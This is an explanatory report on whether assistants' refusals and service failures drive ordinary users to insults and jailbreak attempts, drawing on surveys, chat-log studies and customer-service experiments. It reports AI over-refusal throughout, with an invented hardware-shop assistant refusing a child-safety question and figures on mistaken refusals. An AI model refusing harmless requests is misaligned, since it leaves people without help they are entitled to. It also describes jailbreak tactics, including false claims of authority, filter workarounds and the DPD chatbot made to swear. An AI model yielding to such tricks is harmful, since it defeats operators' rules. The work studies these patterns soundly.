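# Do Unmet Needs Turn Ordinary Users Against AI Assistants?

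## What does it mean to say that unmet needs turn users adversarial?

A deployed assistant is a conversational AI system that the public, customers or employees use. These assistants decline some requests, and some people then insult the assistant, press it, or write a message meant to make it break its own rules. Such a message is a jailbreak attempt, whether or not it succeeds. People attempt jailbreaks for fun, out of curiosity, or to do harm. Another explanation is that a person came with a reasonable goal and became adversarial when the assistant didn't help them achieve it.

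In an invented case, a woman asks the assistant on a hardware shop's website which cleaning products are unsafe to keep in the same cupboard. The assistant replies that it cannot discuss dangerous chemicals. She rewords the question, explaining that she has small children and wants to store the bottles safely, and gets the same reply. Then she falsely claims to be on the shop's safety team, and says the usual limits therefore do not apply to her.

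She has an unmet need, meaning a legitimate goal she brought to the assistant and did not achieve. The first reply was an over-refusal because it refused a harmless question. It was also a service failure, a broader term for any encounter in which the assistant does not give the help a user could reasonably expect. Her second message was a retry because it repeated the same request without deception. Her last message was a reactive jailbreak attempt because it responded to a refusal. If she had opened with the false story, it would have been an up-front attempt.

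The shop can respond in two broad ways. It can arrange a handover, passing people like her to staff who can help. Or it can add a restriction, meaning any measure that limits what users can get, such as stricter refusal training, a filter, a warning or an account ban.

### How an assistant comes to refuse

After its basic training, a language model will continue almost any text, so developers train it further to decline some requests. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, which is to fine-tune the model on harmful queries paired with refusals. Many providers also run separate filters that check a message or a reply and can block it regardless of what the model would have written. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, and a filter appeared to stop about 2% of the requests, returning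 only an error.

The operator, the business that offers the assistant to its customers, adds standing instructions, such as to discuss only its products or to give no medical advice. These can make an assistant decline requests that the underlying model would otherwise answer. Removing the model's own refusals is harder. Kireyev (2026) points out in *RAW* that an operator cannot retune them when it reaches the model through a provider's fixed interface. The hardware shop may therefore have little power to correct a mistaken refusal that its customers meet every day.

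According to Xue and colleagues, models refuse harmless requests because the harmful queries used in training also contain innocent phrases, and the models learn to treat both as signals to refuse. "How to kill a python process", the example in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), is a programmer's question about closing a running program, but it contains the word "kill" and appears to name an animal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separated the safety answers used in training into the refusing sentence and the reason given for it, and found that the refusing sentence itself contributed significantly to false refusals. Models trained on correct safety labels still reject harmless queries, and *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) describes the reasons as poorly understood.

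Whether a model refuses a prompt can also depend on chance, because the model picks its words partly at random. In public chat logs, Kireyev found identical prompts that the same model had refused in one conversation and answered in another.

### Four ways to leave a need unmet

An assistant can fail someone without refusing. It may be unable to help because it lacks the facts or can't access the customer's order. It may also misunderstand the request and answer the wrong question. Li and colleagues mention a variant in which the model reinterprets a request as a harmless one without saying so. In the cleaning products case, by contrast, the assistant refuses by mistake.

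A correct refusal can still leave a need unmet. Suppose a man locked out of his own bank account asks the bank's assistant to skip the identity check. The assistant should decline, but he still cannot reach his money, which is a legitimate goal. Somebody who is refused instructions for a weapon has no unmet need in the sense used here, because the goal is not legitimate. Without this limit, the explanation would be true by definition, since everybody who attempts a jailbreak wants something the assistant has not supplied.

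Users often cannot tell which of these has happened to them. Among the refusals that Li and colleagues collected, 70% gave an ethical reason, 23% gave no reason, and only 1% cited a lack of ability. Every prompt in that set was harmful, so moral language was arguably appropriate. When a model refuses an innocent question in the same terms, it accuses someone who has done nothing wrong. One respondent to a British survey by Grosse and Ebert (2025), *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, gave a very similar reason for pushing back, saying that the chatbot had misread the input and "I was doing nothing wrong".

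### Retries, insults and attempts

Most responses to a failure are not adversarial. Some users leave, and we can't tell from a log whether they gave up in disgust or had got enough help. Any further message in the same conversation counts as re-engagement, which measures activity, not satisfaction. That message may be a complaint, which criticises the service, or an insult, which expresses hostility and may not ask for anything. Insults and jailbreak attempts are both easily labelled "adversarial", but a person can swear at an assistant without trying to get round its rules, or try to get round them politely. Existing categories blur these distinctions. Kireyev's classification of messages sent after a refusal puts threats in the same class as manipulation and role-play tricks, and has no class for insults.

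A retry is different because it contains nothing false and leaves the assistant free to refuse again. People reword questions to repair misunderstandings with each other, and rewording gives the assistant information it lacked. It is the sensible thing to do after a mistaken refusal. Even repeating the same words is reasonable when the same model sometimes answers them and sometimes doesn't.

Counting retries as attacks therefore greatly inflates a study's figures. In Kireyev's logs, 58% of the non-empty messages that followed a refusal were retries and 20% were jailbreak-style, so merging them would give nearly four times as many jailbreak attempts. Grosse and Ebert asked people whether they had ever tried to make a chatbot produce something it had at first refused, and treated everyone who said yes, about a quarter of regular users, as having tried jailbreaking. That quarter would include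 anyone who simply asked twice. The question also misses people who open with a trick, because they have no earlier refusal of that request to report.

Whether a message is adversarial or just a retry depends on whether the user is honest, which logs do not record. If the woman in the hardware shop really did work for its safety team, her last message would be a retry with useful context, even though the wording would be the same.

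### Three ideas that predict a link

The oldest is the frustration-aggression hypothesis. In 1939 John Dollard and fellow psychologists at Yale proposed that blocking a person's progress towards a goal always leads to some form of aggression. Two years later the group weakened this to the claim that frustration prompts several kinds of response, including aggression. Berkowitz (1989), in *Frustration-aggression hypothesis*, argued that a setback inclines a person to aggression to the degree that it feels bad, even when nobody aimed it at them. According to the reference entry *Frustration Aggression Theory*, Robert Baron's work in the 1970s showed that a blocked goal led to aggression only when the block was unexpected.

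Dill and Anderson (1995), in *Effects of frustration justification on hostile aggression*, tested whether a good excuse stops frustration from making people hostile. An experimenter rushed through instructions for folding a paper bird. When a confederate posing as a participant asked for a slower pace, the experimenter apologised and slowed down, refused because a supervisor needed the room, or refused because of personal plans. The real participants then rated the staff, believing the ratings would affect the staff's funding. Ratings were harshest when the excuse was personal plans and milder when it was the supervisor, but even then they were harsher than when the experimenter had slowed down.

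For assistants, the hypothesis predicts angry messages right after a failure, mainly from users who had expected the assistant to work. The kind of failure should matter little, so an assistant that cannot find an order should provoke people about as much as one that refuses a request. The hypothesis predicts insults better than jailbreak attempts, because aggression of the kind Berkowitz discussed is meant to hurt, while a jailbreak attempt is meant to obtain something.

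Psychological reactance fills some of that gap. The psychologist Jack Brehm introduced the term in 1966 for the urge to win back a freedom that someone has threatened or removed. People in this state feel angry, criticize whoever imposed the limit, and want the forbidden thing more. *Counterfinality* retells the textbook case, a 1970s ban in Miami on detergents containing phosphates. Residents smuggled the detergents in from neighbouring counties and rated them as better at cleaning than did people in Tampa, where they were still on sale.

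*Understanding Psychological Reactance*, a 2015 review by Steindl, Jonas and colleagues, reports that when people imagined a landlord barring them from viewing a flat, their heart rate rose at once if the restriction seemed illegitimate, but only after a delay if they heard reasons for it. People showed reactance to restrictions that might not take effect, but tended to rationalise those that were certain. If that carries over to AI assistants, one that refuses a request on Monday and answers it on Tuesday is close to the worst design, because its limits look negotiable. Human likeness also matters. People found advice about saving energy more threatening when it came with a picture of a robotic agent than as plain text, and more threatening still when it came with a film clip of the agent.

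So reactance predicts that users will angrily insist on getting what the assistant withheld. This should happen among users who feel entitled to the answer and believe they can still get it; people who feel powerless tend to give up instead. It should also follow "I won't" more readily than "I can't", though this last prediction is an inference. The experiments involved flats, energy advice and public messages, and none measured whether anyone tried to trick a machine.

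A workaround, by contrast, doesn't require anger. *Theory of Workarounds* (Alter, 2014) defines it as a goal-driven change to an existing way of working, made to get past something people see as blocking what they want to achieve. It depends on an established process or policy, a goal, an obstacle, and the ability to devise and carry out a way past it. In one of Alter's examples, insurance call centre software needs a full set of customer details before it will show a price, so operators enter dummy data to get the quote. *Circumvention of Security* (Blythe, Koppel and Smith, 2013) makes the same point about computer security, where good people who are trying to get their jobs done also break the rules.

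A user with this motive would retry first, since that takes the least effort, and turn to a trick when retries fail. The tone would be flat and practical. Such users would have a task, perhaps a deadline, and enough skill to invent a workaround. They would also learn from what works, so someone whose plain request failed and whose false story succeeded may open with the false story next time. Anyone reading only the second conversation would not see that the trick began as a response to a failed request. Anger and reactance give little reason to expect this learning. Alter's theory is about organisations, however, and expressly excludes attacks by people outside the work system, so it fits an employee using a company assistant better than a stranger using a public one.

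These explanations imply different remedies. A person who only wants the job done would probably stop being adversarial once offered any way to do it, even a telephone number. An angry person may no longer care about getting it done. For reactance, Schumpe and Leander (2025), in *Rebels for a Reason*, argue that a substitute works if it serves the same underlying goal. They cite an experiment in which a peaceful but exciting alternative made sensation seekers less willing to support political violence. Telling people the risks of what they want can backfire with those most committed to it.

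### Three claims that can come apart

"Unmet needs turn users adversarial" bundles together three claims, and evidence for one is regularly mistaken for evidence for the others.

- **The causal claim:** some attempts happen because the assistant failed the user, and would not have happened if it had met the need.
- **The share claim:** attempts of this origin make up a large part of all jailbreak attempts.
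- **The remedy claim:** better help and timely handover reduce attempts more than added restrictions do.

To say that unmet needs turn users adversarial is to claim that those users would not have become adversarial if their needs had been met. The order of events alone can't show this. Someone who intends harm may well ask plainly first and try to trick the assistant only after it refuses. That attempt is reactive, but a failure of service did not cause it.

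Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant receives 1,000 adversarial attempts a month. 850 are up-front attempts by people who are playing, testing the system or looking for something harmful. The other 150 follow a refusal, and 60 of those would not have happened if the assistant had helped. The causal claim is then true because unmet needs led to those 60 attempts, but the share claim is false because they are only 6% of the total. Perfect help and instant handover could remove at most 60 attempts. If a policy of account bans deters 100 attempts and provokes 20 new ones, it removes a net 80, which is more than 60, so the remedy claim is also false.

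Unmet needs might instead lie behind 600 of the 1,000 attempts, but handover would change little if most of those followed correct refusals that a human colleague would have to repeat. The remedy claim could be true even if unmet needs lay behind only 60 attempts, provided the bans provoked as many attempts as they deterred.

The comparison between help and restriction also depends on the type of restriction. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* describes how stricter refusal training tends to increase refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, along with refusals of harmful requests. It can therefore create the unmet needs that better help is supposed to remove. A ban or warning aimed at people who have already made attempts doesn't necessarily create them. A count of attempts also doesn't distinguish between the people making them. Sixty fewer attempts from people like the hardware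 shop's customer would matter to the shop, but would do little for public safety if the people seeking harm carried on as before.

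## Why do ordinary people try to get round an assistant's refusals?

Much of the research on motive studies people who jailbreak as a hobby, but Grosse and Ebert studied the general public. In June and July 2024 they screened 3,270 UK adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The sample closely matched the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. Just over a third used a chatbot at least once a week, and these regular users received a longer questionnaire. After discarding careless and hurried responses, the researchers had 906 to analyse.

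Of the 834 people who answered a question about refusals, 351 (42%) said a chatbot had intentionally refused them at least once. They were then asked whether they had ever tried to make it produce something it had at first refused. Of the 338 who answered, 231 (68%) had tried, 114 of them once and 117 several times. The 68% may be a little high, because people who argued with a refusal are probably more likely to remember it.

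### What the 231 said they wanted

The questionnaire offered three motives and a space to write in another, and people could choose more than one. Of the 231 people, 129 chose exploring the chatbot's capabilities or boundaries, 121 chose fun and 120 chose obtaining information. The option about boundaries was included only because people who tested a draft had suggested it. Since it became the most popular answer, other motives missing from the list might also have been popular.

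People who wanted only the information are the most likely to have had a blocked task, so the overlap between motives matters. Of the 231 people, 126 ticked exactly one motive, 65 ticked two, 38 ticked all three and two wrote in their own. The paper gives 191 for a single motive, apparently because people with two motives were subtracted once instead of twice. Its figure of 82 for people who wanted only information similarly includes those who ticked one other box. Removing them leaves between 17 and 82 people, or 7% to 35% of the total. If the 65 were spread evenly across the three possible pairs of motives, the number would be about 39, or one in six.

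The survey probably makes people who were refused information look more common among jailbreakers than they are, because it misses jailbreaks tried before any refusal and counts simple retries after one. Hobbyists and people with something to hide seem more likely than most to start with a trick, though only conversation logs can show how common that is. Someone who just reworded a refused question about a medicine would naturally tick "information".

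That box also doesn't distinguish a request for a recipe from a request for bomb-making instructions. The two write-in answers do describe blocked tasks, but they are only examples. One came from the user whose input the chatbot had misread, and the other from someone writing a book that called for a gory scene.

About a third of the men in the sample had pushed back, compared with about a sixth of the women. Among the women, 33 of 60 named information as a motive and 21 named fun, while the men named fun and boundaries slightly more often than information. These differences in motive were not statistically significant, and a regression using traits such as age, gender and self-rated skill did not predict who would push back.

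### The hobbyists

Play and curiosity are the best documented motives, partly because people who have them like to talk about it. In *Summon a demon and bind it*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2025) interviewed 28 people who attack language models to find their limits, an activity known as red teaming. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out. The researchers approached the most active people in online discussions and asked each to suggest others. The interviewees included Microsoft and Google staff, PhD students, an artist and an inventory manager at a weed farm.

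Most of the interviewees did it for fun. "Does it need a purpose?" one asked. Another would wonder whether a model would do a particular thing, then go through an hour or two of trial and error in what they called a trance. Many were also worried about the technology and wanted to show the public that the companies did not have it under control. Some were paid to do it or hoped to be hired. Attention was a reward too, and one interviewee recalled that 100,000 people had seen a post in which ChatGPT rewrote a rap song in the style of Chaucer.

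Several interviewees described games in which the goal was to get the model to do something specific, such as suggest crimes or explain how to raise the dead. One had challenged friends and family to play. Such games make it hard to infer motive from the content of a request, because a log would contain somebody asking for ideas for crimes and nothing to mark it as a joke.

Blocked tasks hardly appear among the motives that Inie and colleagues report. Their first pass through the transcripts used 265 labels, including "frustration" and "goal: getting around block", but neither is in the finished account of motives. This is weak evidence against the idea that unmet needs matter, because the researchers went looking for enthusiasts. They could not have found much malice either, because they define red teaming as non-malicious and acknowledge that people were unlikely to tell them about anything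 illegal.

Press coverage from the same period describes the same kind of person. Fortune (2023) profiled Alex Albert, who ran a website where visitors posted jailbreak prompts and voted on them. He compared a success to unlocking the next level of a video game. In The Star's *Jailbreaking AI chatbots is tech’s new pastime* (2023), Burrell, a researcher at the institute Data & Society, suggested that such prompts give people a sense of control over a new technology. The article opens with ChatGPT refusing to explain how to pick a lock on the grounds that it is illegal. That request could come from a burglar or from someone locked out of their own home.

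### How much skill it takes

If jailbreaking took a hobbyist's skill, ordinary users could not do it. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, tested this with 92 people recruited through social media and word of mouth. All had used ChatGPT before, and half rated their knowledge of jailbreaking at five or below on a ten-point scale. Everyone had to get GPT-3.5, then a widely used model, to write a believable fake news story. They could try as often as they liked, and each received a $15 gift card.

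The self-described experts did better, and some novices failed every time, but inexperienced participants often succeeded. Letting people use a second chatbot for help made no statistically significant difference. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so the success rates are weak evidence about current assistants. But attempting a jailbreak still takes no special skill. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that real attempts were no more complex than ordinary conversations, even in communities devoted to jailbreaking.

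The experiment cannot explain why people attempt jailbreaks, because participants did not choose their goal. It does show that whether someone starts with a plain request reveals little about their motive. All the participants were trying to get the same forbidden fake story, but 39 of the 46 novices began by simply asking for it, compared with 11 of the 46 experts.

### Companions and role-play

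The survey did not offer wanting sexual or violent fiction as an answer, but this is a common reason for trying to get round the filter on companion and role-play apps. In *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,078 Reddit posts from communities that discuss Character.AI, a service on which people create characters and chat with them. Some users complained that characters made unsolicited sexual advances, but complaints that scenes were too tame were far more common. The filter could cut off a reply halfway through, sometimes at a story's climax. Users also found it inconsistent, because characters still made degrading remarks about people's gender or ability.

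Some of these users asked on Reddit for ways round the filter, and others suggested some. People who posted their successes got admiring replies. So a user may start trying to get round the filter out of annoyance at an interrupted love scene, then continue for the admiration.

It is hard to tell how large this group is. *Me and My Bot* (2026) found that sexual role-play was the main subject of fewer than 8% of Reddit posts about relationships with AI companions, while companionship and romance each accounted for roughly six times as many. That probably understates the interest, because some forums prohibit explicit material, people censor themselves in public, and a post about companionship that also mentioned sex counted only as companionship. In the community studied in *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), 8.1% of users raised censorship and 3.4% mentioned sexual or flirtatious traits. None of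 these figures counts attempts to get round refusals, and a person can complain about a filter without trying to get past it.

Many users who are refused switch to a platform that allows what they want, which is easier than tricking the assistant. *Technically Love* (2026) describes discontent on Reddit when users thought a platform had tightened its limits on sexual, violent or emotionally intense role-play. The posts commonly recommended platforms with looser rules. A user quoted in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026), frustrated by Character.AI's filter, looked for chatbots without one.

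Whether such users have a legitimate goal can depend on facts missing from their posts. An adult who wants an explicit love story has a reasonable case, but a 14-year-old, whom the filter should block, might use exactly the same words to get past it. When Kieserman and colleagues collected their data, Character.AI accepted American users from the age of 13, and its many characters set in schools suggested a young audience.

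### People who want help with their health

The evidence so far on health shows plenty of anger at refusals but very little trickery, even though the need is serious and assistants are cautious. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 Americans who used chatbots for mental health support, 13 of whom had met a refusal, and interviewed six users in depth. One man had been chatting about how alcohol tired him more as he got older when the assistant said it could not give medical advice and told him to see a doctor. He felt that it was no longer on his side and wondered what it would do with what he had told it. Another man had come to think of ChatGPT as a friend, and his reaction was "how dare you?"

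Theories of frustration and reactance predict these feelings. Yet the people interviewed described coming to accept the refusal, sometimes while still feeling that nobody could help them, or moving to another system. One switched to Gemini, which would not go as deep as she wanted but at least offered some guidance. Six people are far too few to show that workarounds are rare, and the interviews were about how refusals felt, so a workaround might not have come up. Outside the interviews, *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) cites users who said they had to "fight with AI to get empathy", although that could mean anything from rephrasing a sentence to making up a story.

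Bland answers may also disappoint users more often than refusals do. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) reports interviews with 18 women who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. Fifteen found the chatbots useful, and ten had made health decisions based on the answers. Some complained that the information was generic or told them nothing new. A vague answer also leaves a need unmet, but unlike a refusal, it gives the user no obvious rule to get round.

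### Sorting the motives

For the question of whether better help would reduce attempts, the useful way to classify motives is by what would have satisfied the person.

| Motive | What the person wants | What better help could do |
|---|---|---|
| Play | Amusement, a challenge, an audience | Little, because beating the refusal is the game |
| Curiosity and testing | To learn where the limits are, sometimes in order to warn others | Little, though a clear account of the limits might satisfy a few |
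| Excluded content | Sexual, violent or emotionally intense role-play | Depends on whether the operator is willing to offer it to that user |
| Harm | The means to hurt or deceive somebody | Nothing, since the help would itself be the harm |
| Blocked legitimate task | An answer or a piece of work the person could reasonably expect | A great deal, from the assistant or from a member of staff |

Play and curiosity are the best-supported motives. They are the main ones in interviews with enthusiasts, and in Grosse and Ebert's survey of ordinary users, each was a motive for more than half of those who had tried to get round a refusal. Grosse and Ebert doubt that "jailbreaking" is the right word in most cases and suggest "exploring a new technology" instead.

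The 120 people who named information as a motive are 13% of all the regular users. But information was the only stated motive for at most 35% of those who pushed back, and some of that group were just retrying or wanted something the assistant was right to withhold. On this evidence, blocked legitimate tasks are a substantial minority motive among ordinary users.

Unmet needs probably explain a smaller share of attempts than of the people who make them. The survey counts each person once, however often they have tried. Most of the enthusiasts whom Inie and colleagues interviewed spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on a single attack, and might start another the next day. Someone who wanted a gory scene for a book may try twice and then write it themselves.

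People do want excluded content, but the demand seems concentrated on a few kinds of app. It is unclear how far it extends to general assistants, because a survey respondent who wanted erotica could have ticked "fun", "information" or both.

Self-reports are nearly useless for measuring how many people try to get round refusals to cause harm. The survey did not offer that motive as an answer, and few people would have chosen it. Such misuse certainly happens. Yu and colleagues based their fake news assignment on what they describe as the first known arrest for misusing ChatGPT in that way. The absence of this motive from surveys and interviews does not show that the share is close to zero.

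### Why stated motives are weak evidence of cause

Even if all 120 people who said they wanted information were telling the truth, the causal claim depends on what they would have done if the assistant had helped, and nobody asked them that. The person writing the book would presumably have taken the gory scene and carried on with the chapter, while someone who mainly enjoyed the contest would have looked for a harder request.

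The question about motive also has no comparison group, because the 107 people who met a refusal and let it go were not asked it. They may have wanted information just as much as those who pushed back. Searching for information was the main reason the whole sample gave for using chatbots in their free time, so people who pushed back and gave that reason may have been describing why they use chatbots in general, not why they pushed back when others didn't.

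The survey also asked respondents for a single account, though about half of the 231 had pushed back several times. Someone who ticked two motives may have had both at once or each on a different occasion. Respondents will also have simplified some of this in recalling it, and curiosity is easier to admit to than anger, which was not among the options. Grosse and Ebert suggest that some information seeking may really be a sign of frustration with a chatbot that works badly, but they leave that question for later research.

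If refusals provoke reactance, users' stated motives can also hide the influence of those refusals. For example, a man might ask an assistant a harmless question about household poisons, get a stern refusal, and spend the next half hour finding out what else it won't discuss. Asked for his motive, he would accurately tick "explore boundaries" and be counted as a curious user with no unmet need, although he had no interest in the assistant's boundaries until it mistakenly refused his question.

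## Does failed customer service make people hostile to chatbots?

In January 2024 Ashley Beauchamp, a musician in London, asked the delivery company DPD's chatbot about a missing parcel and ended up getting it to swear and write a poem about its own uselessness. The chatbot couldn't tell him anything about the parcel, pass him on to a person or give him the call centre's number. Unlike the survey respondents who ticked "fun" or "explore boundaries", Beauchamp explained why he changed course. He told Sky News, as quoted by Barrhead News, that he was so frustrated by everything it couldn't do "that I tried to find out what it actually could do".

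*AI chatbot calls itself 'useless,' writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reports that Beauchamp then asked the chatbot for a joke, followed by a poem, and it wrote about a chatbot named DPD that could not track parcels. It called DPD the worst delivery firm in the world. It mentioned a rule against swearing, then swore when he asked it to. DPD blamed an error after a system update and switched off the AI part. Beauchamp posted the exchange online and said he was no closer to finding his parcel but had spent an entertaining ten minutes.

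Asking a delivery company's chatbot to swear when it has a rule against swearing is a mild jailbreak attempt, though asking it for a joke is not. In this case, the attempt was a reaction to the service failure, which came first. The customer's account also implies that he would not have started if the chatbot had found the parcel, which is about as much support as one story can give to the claim that failed service causes hostility. But by the time he asked for poems he was playing, and a survey of motives might have recorded only that he did it for fun.

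The case shows that this sequence happens, but not how often. It became news because the poem was funny, while customers who gave up, or who swore at a chatbot that only repeated its menu, had nothing worth posting. The faulty update may also have mattered, because before it the customer might have asked for a joke, got nowhere and left.

### What a failure does to people's mood

The best evidence that failure itself causes bad feeling comes from a randomised experiment. Følstad, Law and van As (2024), in *Conversational Breakdown in a Customer Service Chatbot*, had 257 people in the UK carry out three tasks with the chatbot of a fictitious bank. For each person, the chatbot failed on the first, second or third task, or on none. In each failure, it guessed wrongly at what the person wanted, asked them to reword the request, and then said it couldn't help. About half the participants had important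 tasks, such as asking about an unknown transaction, and the rest had minor ones, such as scheduling automatic payments.

The failures upset people, but not for long. Among those whose important first task failed, the average rating on a nine-point scale from unpleasant to pleasant fell from 6.9 to 4.6. Their sense of control fell by a similar amount. "Frustrated" and "annoyed" were the words people used most. When the next task went well, both ratings returned to about where they had started.

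Trust in the chatbot as a whole took longer to recover. On a seven-point scale, it averaged just over 5 among people who had experienced no failure, about 4.3 among those whose first task had failed, and about 3.5 among those whose last task had failed. Følstad and colleagues suggest that a recent failure is easier to remember, and that an early one leaves time for the chatbot to show that it works.

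Two of the results fit poorly with the idea that failure makes people hostile. Anger normally comes with arousal, but ratings of how calm or excited people felt barely changed, except in the group whose important task failed last. Most participants seem to have been annoyed but not agitated. The importance of the task also didn't affect how far mood or trust fell, even though an unexplained payment should worry people more than a scheduling question.

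The artificial setting may account for both. The money was imaginary, and one participant felt "slightly frustrated but relieved it's only an experiment". The researchers also excluded 77 people who had not completed all the tasks, which would have included anyone who quit in anger after a failure.

### Customers who arrive angry

Real customers are often angry before they reach the chatbot. Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues studied this situation in four online experiments in *Blame the Bot* (2022). Participants imagined trying to buy or exchange a camera before a trip. In the version meant to anger them, the company had also kept them on hold and passed them between representatives. They then chatted with either a plain "Automated Customer Service Center" or "Jamie", which had a face and wrote as "I". In most versions the chat ended with a promise that a representative would be in touch, so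 the chatbot left the matter open rather than failing outright.

These were the average ratings from participants who had read the angry version:

| Rating | People in the experiment | Plain chatbot | Humanlike chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the chat (1 to 5 stars) | 197 | 2.58 | 2.09 |
| Opinion of the company (1 to 7) | 365 | 5.06 | 4.28 |
| Intention to buy (1 to 7) | 171 | 3.57 | 2.73 |
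| Opinion of the company, no warning (1 to 7) | 302 | 4.63 | 3.90 |
| Opinion of the company, after a warning not to expect much (1 to 7) | 302 | 4.25 | 4.32 |

Crolic and colleagues attribute the gap to disappointment. People expected more of Jamie than of the other chatbot, but afterwards they rated the two equally effective. Participants who were not angry did not rate Jamie lower, and those who had read a sad story preferred Jamie. When the chatbot fully answered the question, the gap disappeared even among angry participants, although that comparison fell just short of statistical significance.

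The warning also removed the gap, but the average opinion hardly changed, because opinions rose by about 0.4 points among people who met Jamie and fell by about 0.4 among those who met the plain chatbot. On this evidence, lowering expectations helps a chatbot that promises too much and may harm one that doesn't.

Other experiments suggest that a humanlike design does not make failures worse for everyone. In *Anger Against the Algorithm?*, Bellger, Brendel and colleagues (2024) tested 210 people and found that those who perceived an AI system as more human were less angry and frustrated about its errors. In *Who's Bad?*, Hildebrandt, Lichtenberg and colleagues found no effect on anger or frustration, though people who saw a chatbot as more human were less inclined to criticise it to others. Neither experiment set out to make people angry first, which may be why the results differ from those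 of Crolic and colleagues.

Low ratings are a very mild form of hostility, and in the camera experiments the anger came mainly from the story about waiting on hold. Alfred Brendel, who worked on both experiments with contrary results, has also studied aggression itself. His team saw no increase in frustration or aggression when its chatbots worked without errors. In an experiment with 201 people where the chatbots made a series of errors, frustration led to aggression, as the frustration-aggression hypothesis predicts, particularly in impulsive people. His university reports that he advises developers to be cautious about humanlike features (TU Dresden, 2024).

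Crolic and colleagues also analysed 461,689 chats between a mobile phone company's customers and its chatbot in 2016 and 2017. Customers who left a rating gave an average of 2.2 stars out of five. Fewer than one word in a thousand in customers' messages was on a standard list of angry words, so most of these dissatisfied customers do not seem to have expressed any anger to the chatbot. Anger was related to chat length and to how unevenly the chatbot understood the customer, so some of it probably began during the conversation.

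### What bank customers did instead

*A Conversation Analysis of Non-Progress and Coping Strategies* (Li, Yeh and colleagues, 2020) examined what customers of a Taiwanese bank did when its chatbot failed them and they were free to leave. It covered three months of conversations with 1,685 customers in 2017. The chatbot failed to move the conversation forward in 9.4% of exchanges. Nearly all failures happened when customers typed their messages, with a failure rate of 25% for typed messages and 0.4% for button presses.

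Customers tried again more often than they left. After 35% of failures, they rephrased, added words, repeated themselves or asked something related. Li and colleagues class the other 65% as quitting, but that includes the 41% of failures after which the customer only changed the subject. Customers left the conversation after 24% of failures, including 18% after which they stayed away for more than ten days.

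When customers abandoned the chatbot, they did so after a single failure in 45% of cases and after no more than three failures in a row in 90%. Li and colleagues suggest that customers gave up easily because they had other ways to get help, such as the bank's website, its app or a local branch.

Companies see less hostility when customers leave after one failure, because those customers never send the angry messages that might have followed. The people who stay are either unusually persistent or have nowhere else to go. Beauchamp, who could not get a telephone number out of the chatbot, may have had nowhere else to go. If so, a company that hides its phone number will get more angry messages than one whose chatbot is equally bad but easy to bypass.

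Customers may also show signs that they are about to abandon a chatbot. *Predicting and Exploring Abandonment Signals in a Banking Task-Oriented Chatbot Service* describes a model, built on a log of 1,373 users, that predicted abandonment with an F1 score of 0.80. The F1 score accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and its maximum is 1.

The Taiwanese study has no category for insults, but customers may still have insulted the chatbot. Before analysing the failures, the researchers excluded the 5.5% of exchanges unrelated to the chatbot's banking purpose, such as small talk, and these may have included insults.

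Zhang, Liang and Wu (2024) asked about feelings in *When chatbots fail*, and their participants described anger, frustration, betrayal and a sense of defeat. The researchers sorted the responses into seeking support, active coping, acceptance and withdrawal. They did not list trickery, though active coping could conceivably include it.

### When insults and jailbreak messages appear

Chat logs from language models contain insults, which appear at different points in a conversation than jailbreak messages do. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, searched 777,453 English conversations with 25 models. Most of the users were testing and comparing models on a public website between April and August 2023. The researchers' word list had one group of categories for insults, threats, swearing and hate, and another for pressure on the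 model, which covered jailbreak messages, aggressive demands and false claims of authority.

Pressure was most common in the first message, at 1.14%. It halved in the second message and rose to only 0.74% by the twelfth. In conversations with at least twelve user messages, insults and other angry language rose from 0.53% of second messages to 1.25% of twelfth messages. Zeng and colleagues conclude that people arrive with prepared jailbreaks but become abusive through frustration.

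This timing counts against the idea that failures within a conversation cause most jailbreak attempts, since many attempts come before the model could have failed. Failures in earlier conversations could still be a cause, but the researchers could not trace them because the data do not identify users.

Zeng and colleagues also looked at messages sent straight after the assistant apologised, since an apology is a rough sign that it has let the user down. The word list flagged 3.16% of these messages as hostile, compared with 1.66% of other messages, a difference of about 15 per thousand. The link remained when the researchers excluded refusals and when they excluded conversations containing any jailbreak message, so it isn't just a by-product of models apologising as they turn down jailbreaks.

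Some of the link between chatbot apologies and user hostility reflects people who were already hostile. When Zeng and colleagues controlled for other features of the conversation, the odds of a hostile message were 1.56 times as high after an apology. When they also controlled for hostility in the user's previous message, the ratio fell to 1.25. People may be annoyed by something other than the apology. More than half of the genuine apologies deflected the request without fixing anything, and difficult requests could lead to both apologies and bad temper. The researchers make no causal claim.

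When the researchers had a language model check samples of the messages flagged by the word list, 82% of the jailbreak flags were correct, but only 30% of the insult flags and 12% of the swearing flags were. False alarms included fiction and quoted text, so some of the apparent rise in anger could come from stories getting ruder as they go on. If false alarms were equally common after apologies and elsewhere, the true difference would be closer to 6 messages per thousand than 15, although the list also missed some real hostility.

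Dropping the least reliable categories strengthened the link with apologies, but the remaining categories still combined insults and threats with sexual demands, false claims of authority and jailbreak messages. The analysis therefore cannot show whether a disappointed user is more likely to insult the model or try to trick it, the distinction that matters most here.

Better detection of frustrated users would help. *Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!* (Hernandez Caralt, Sekulić and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of doing this in a deployed customer system. A language model did best, with a 16% relative improvement in F1 score, while ready-made open-source tools had clear limitations. A simple count of insults can mislead, because a message like the one in the paper's title contains an insult but is also a clear request for a handover.

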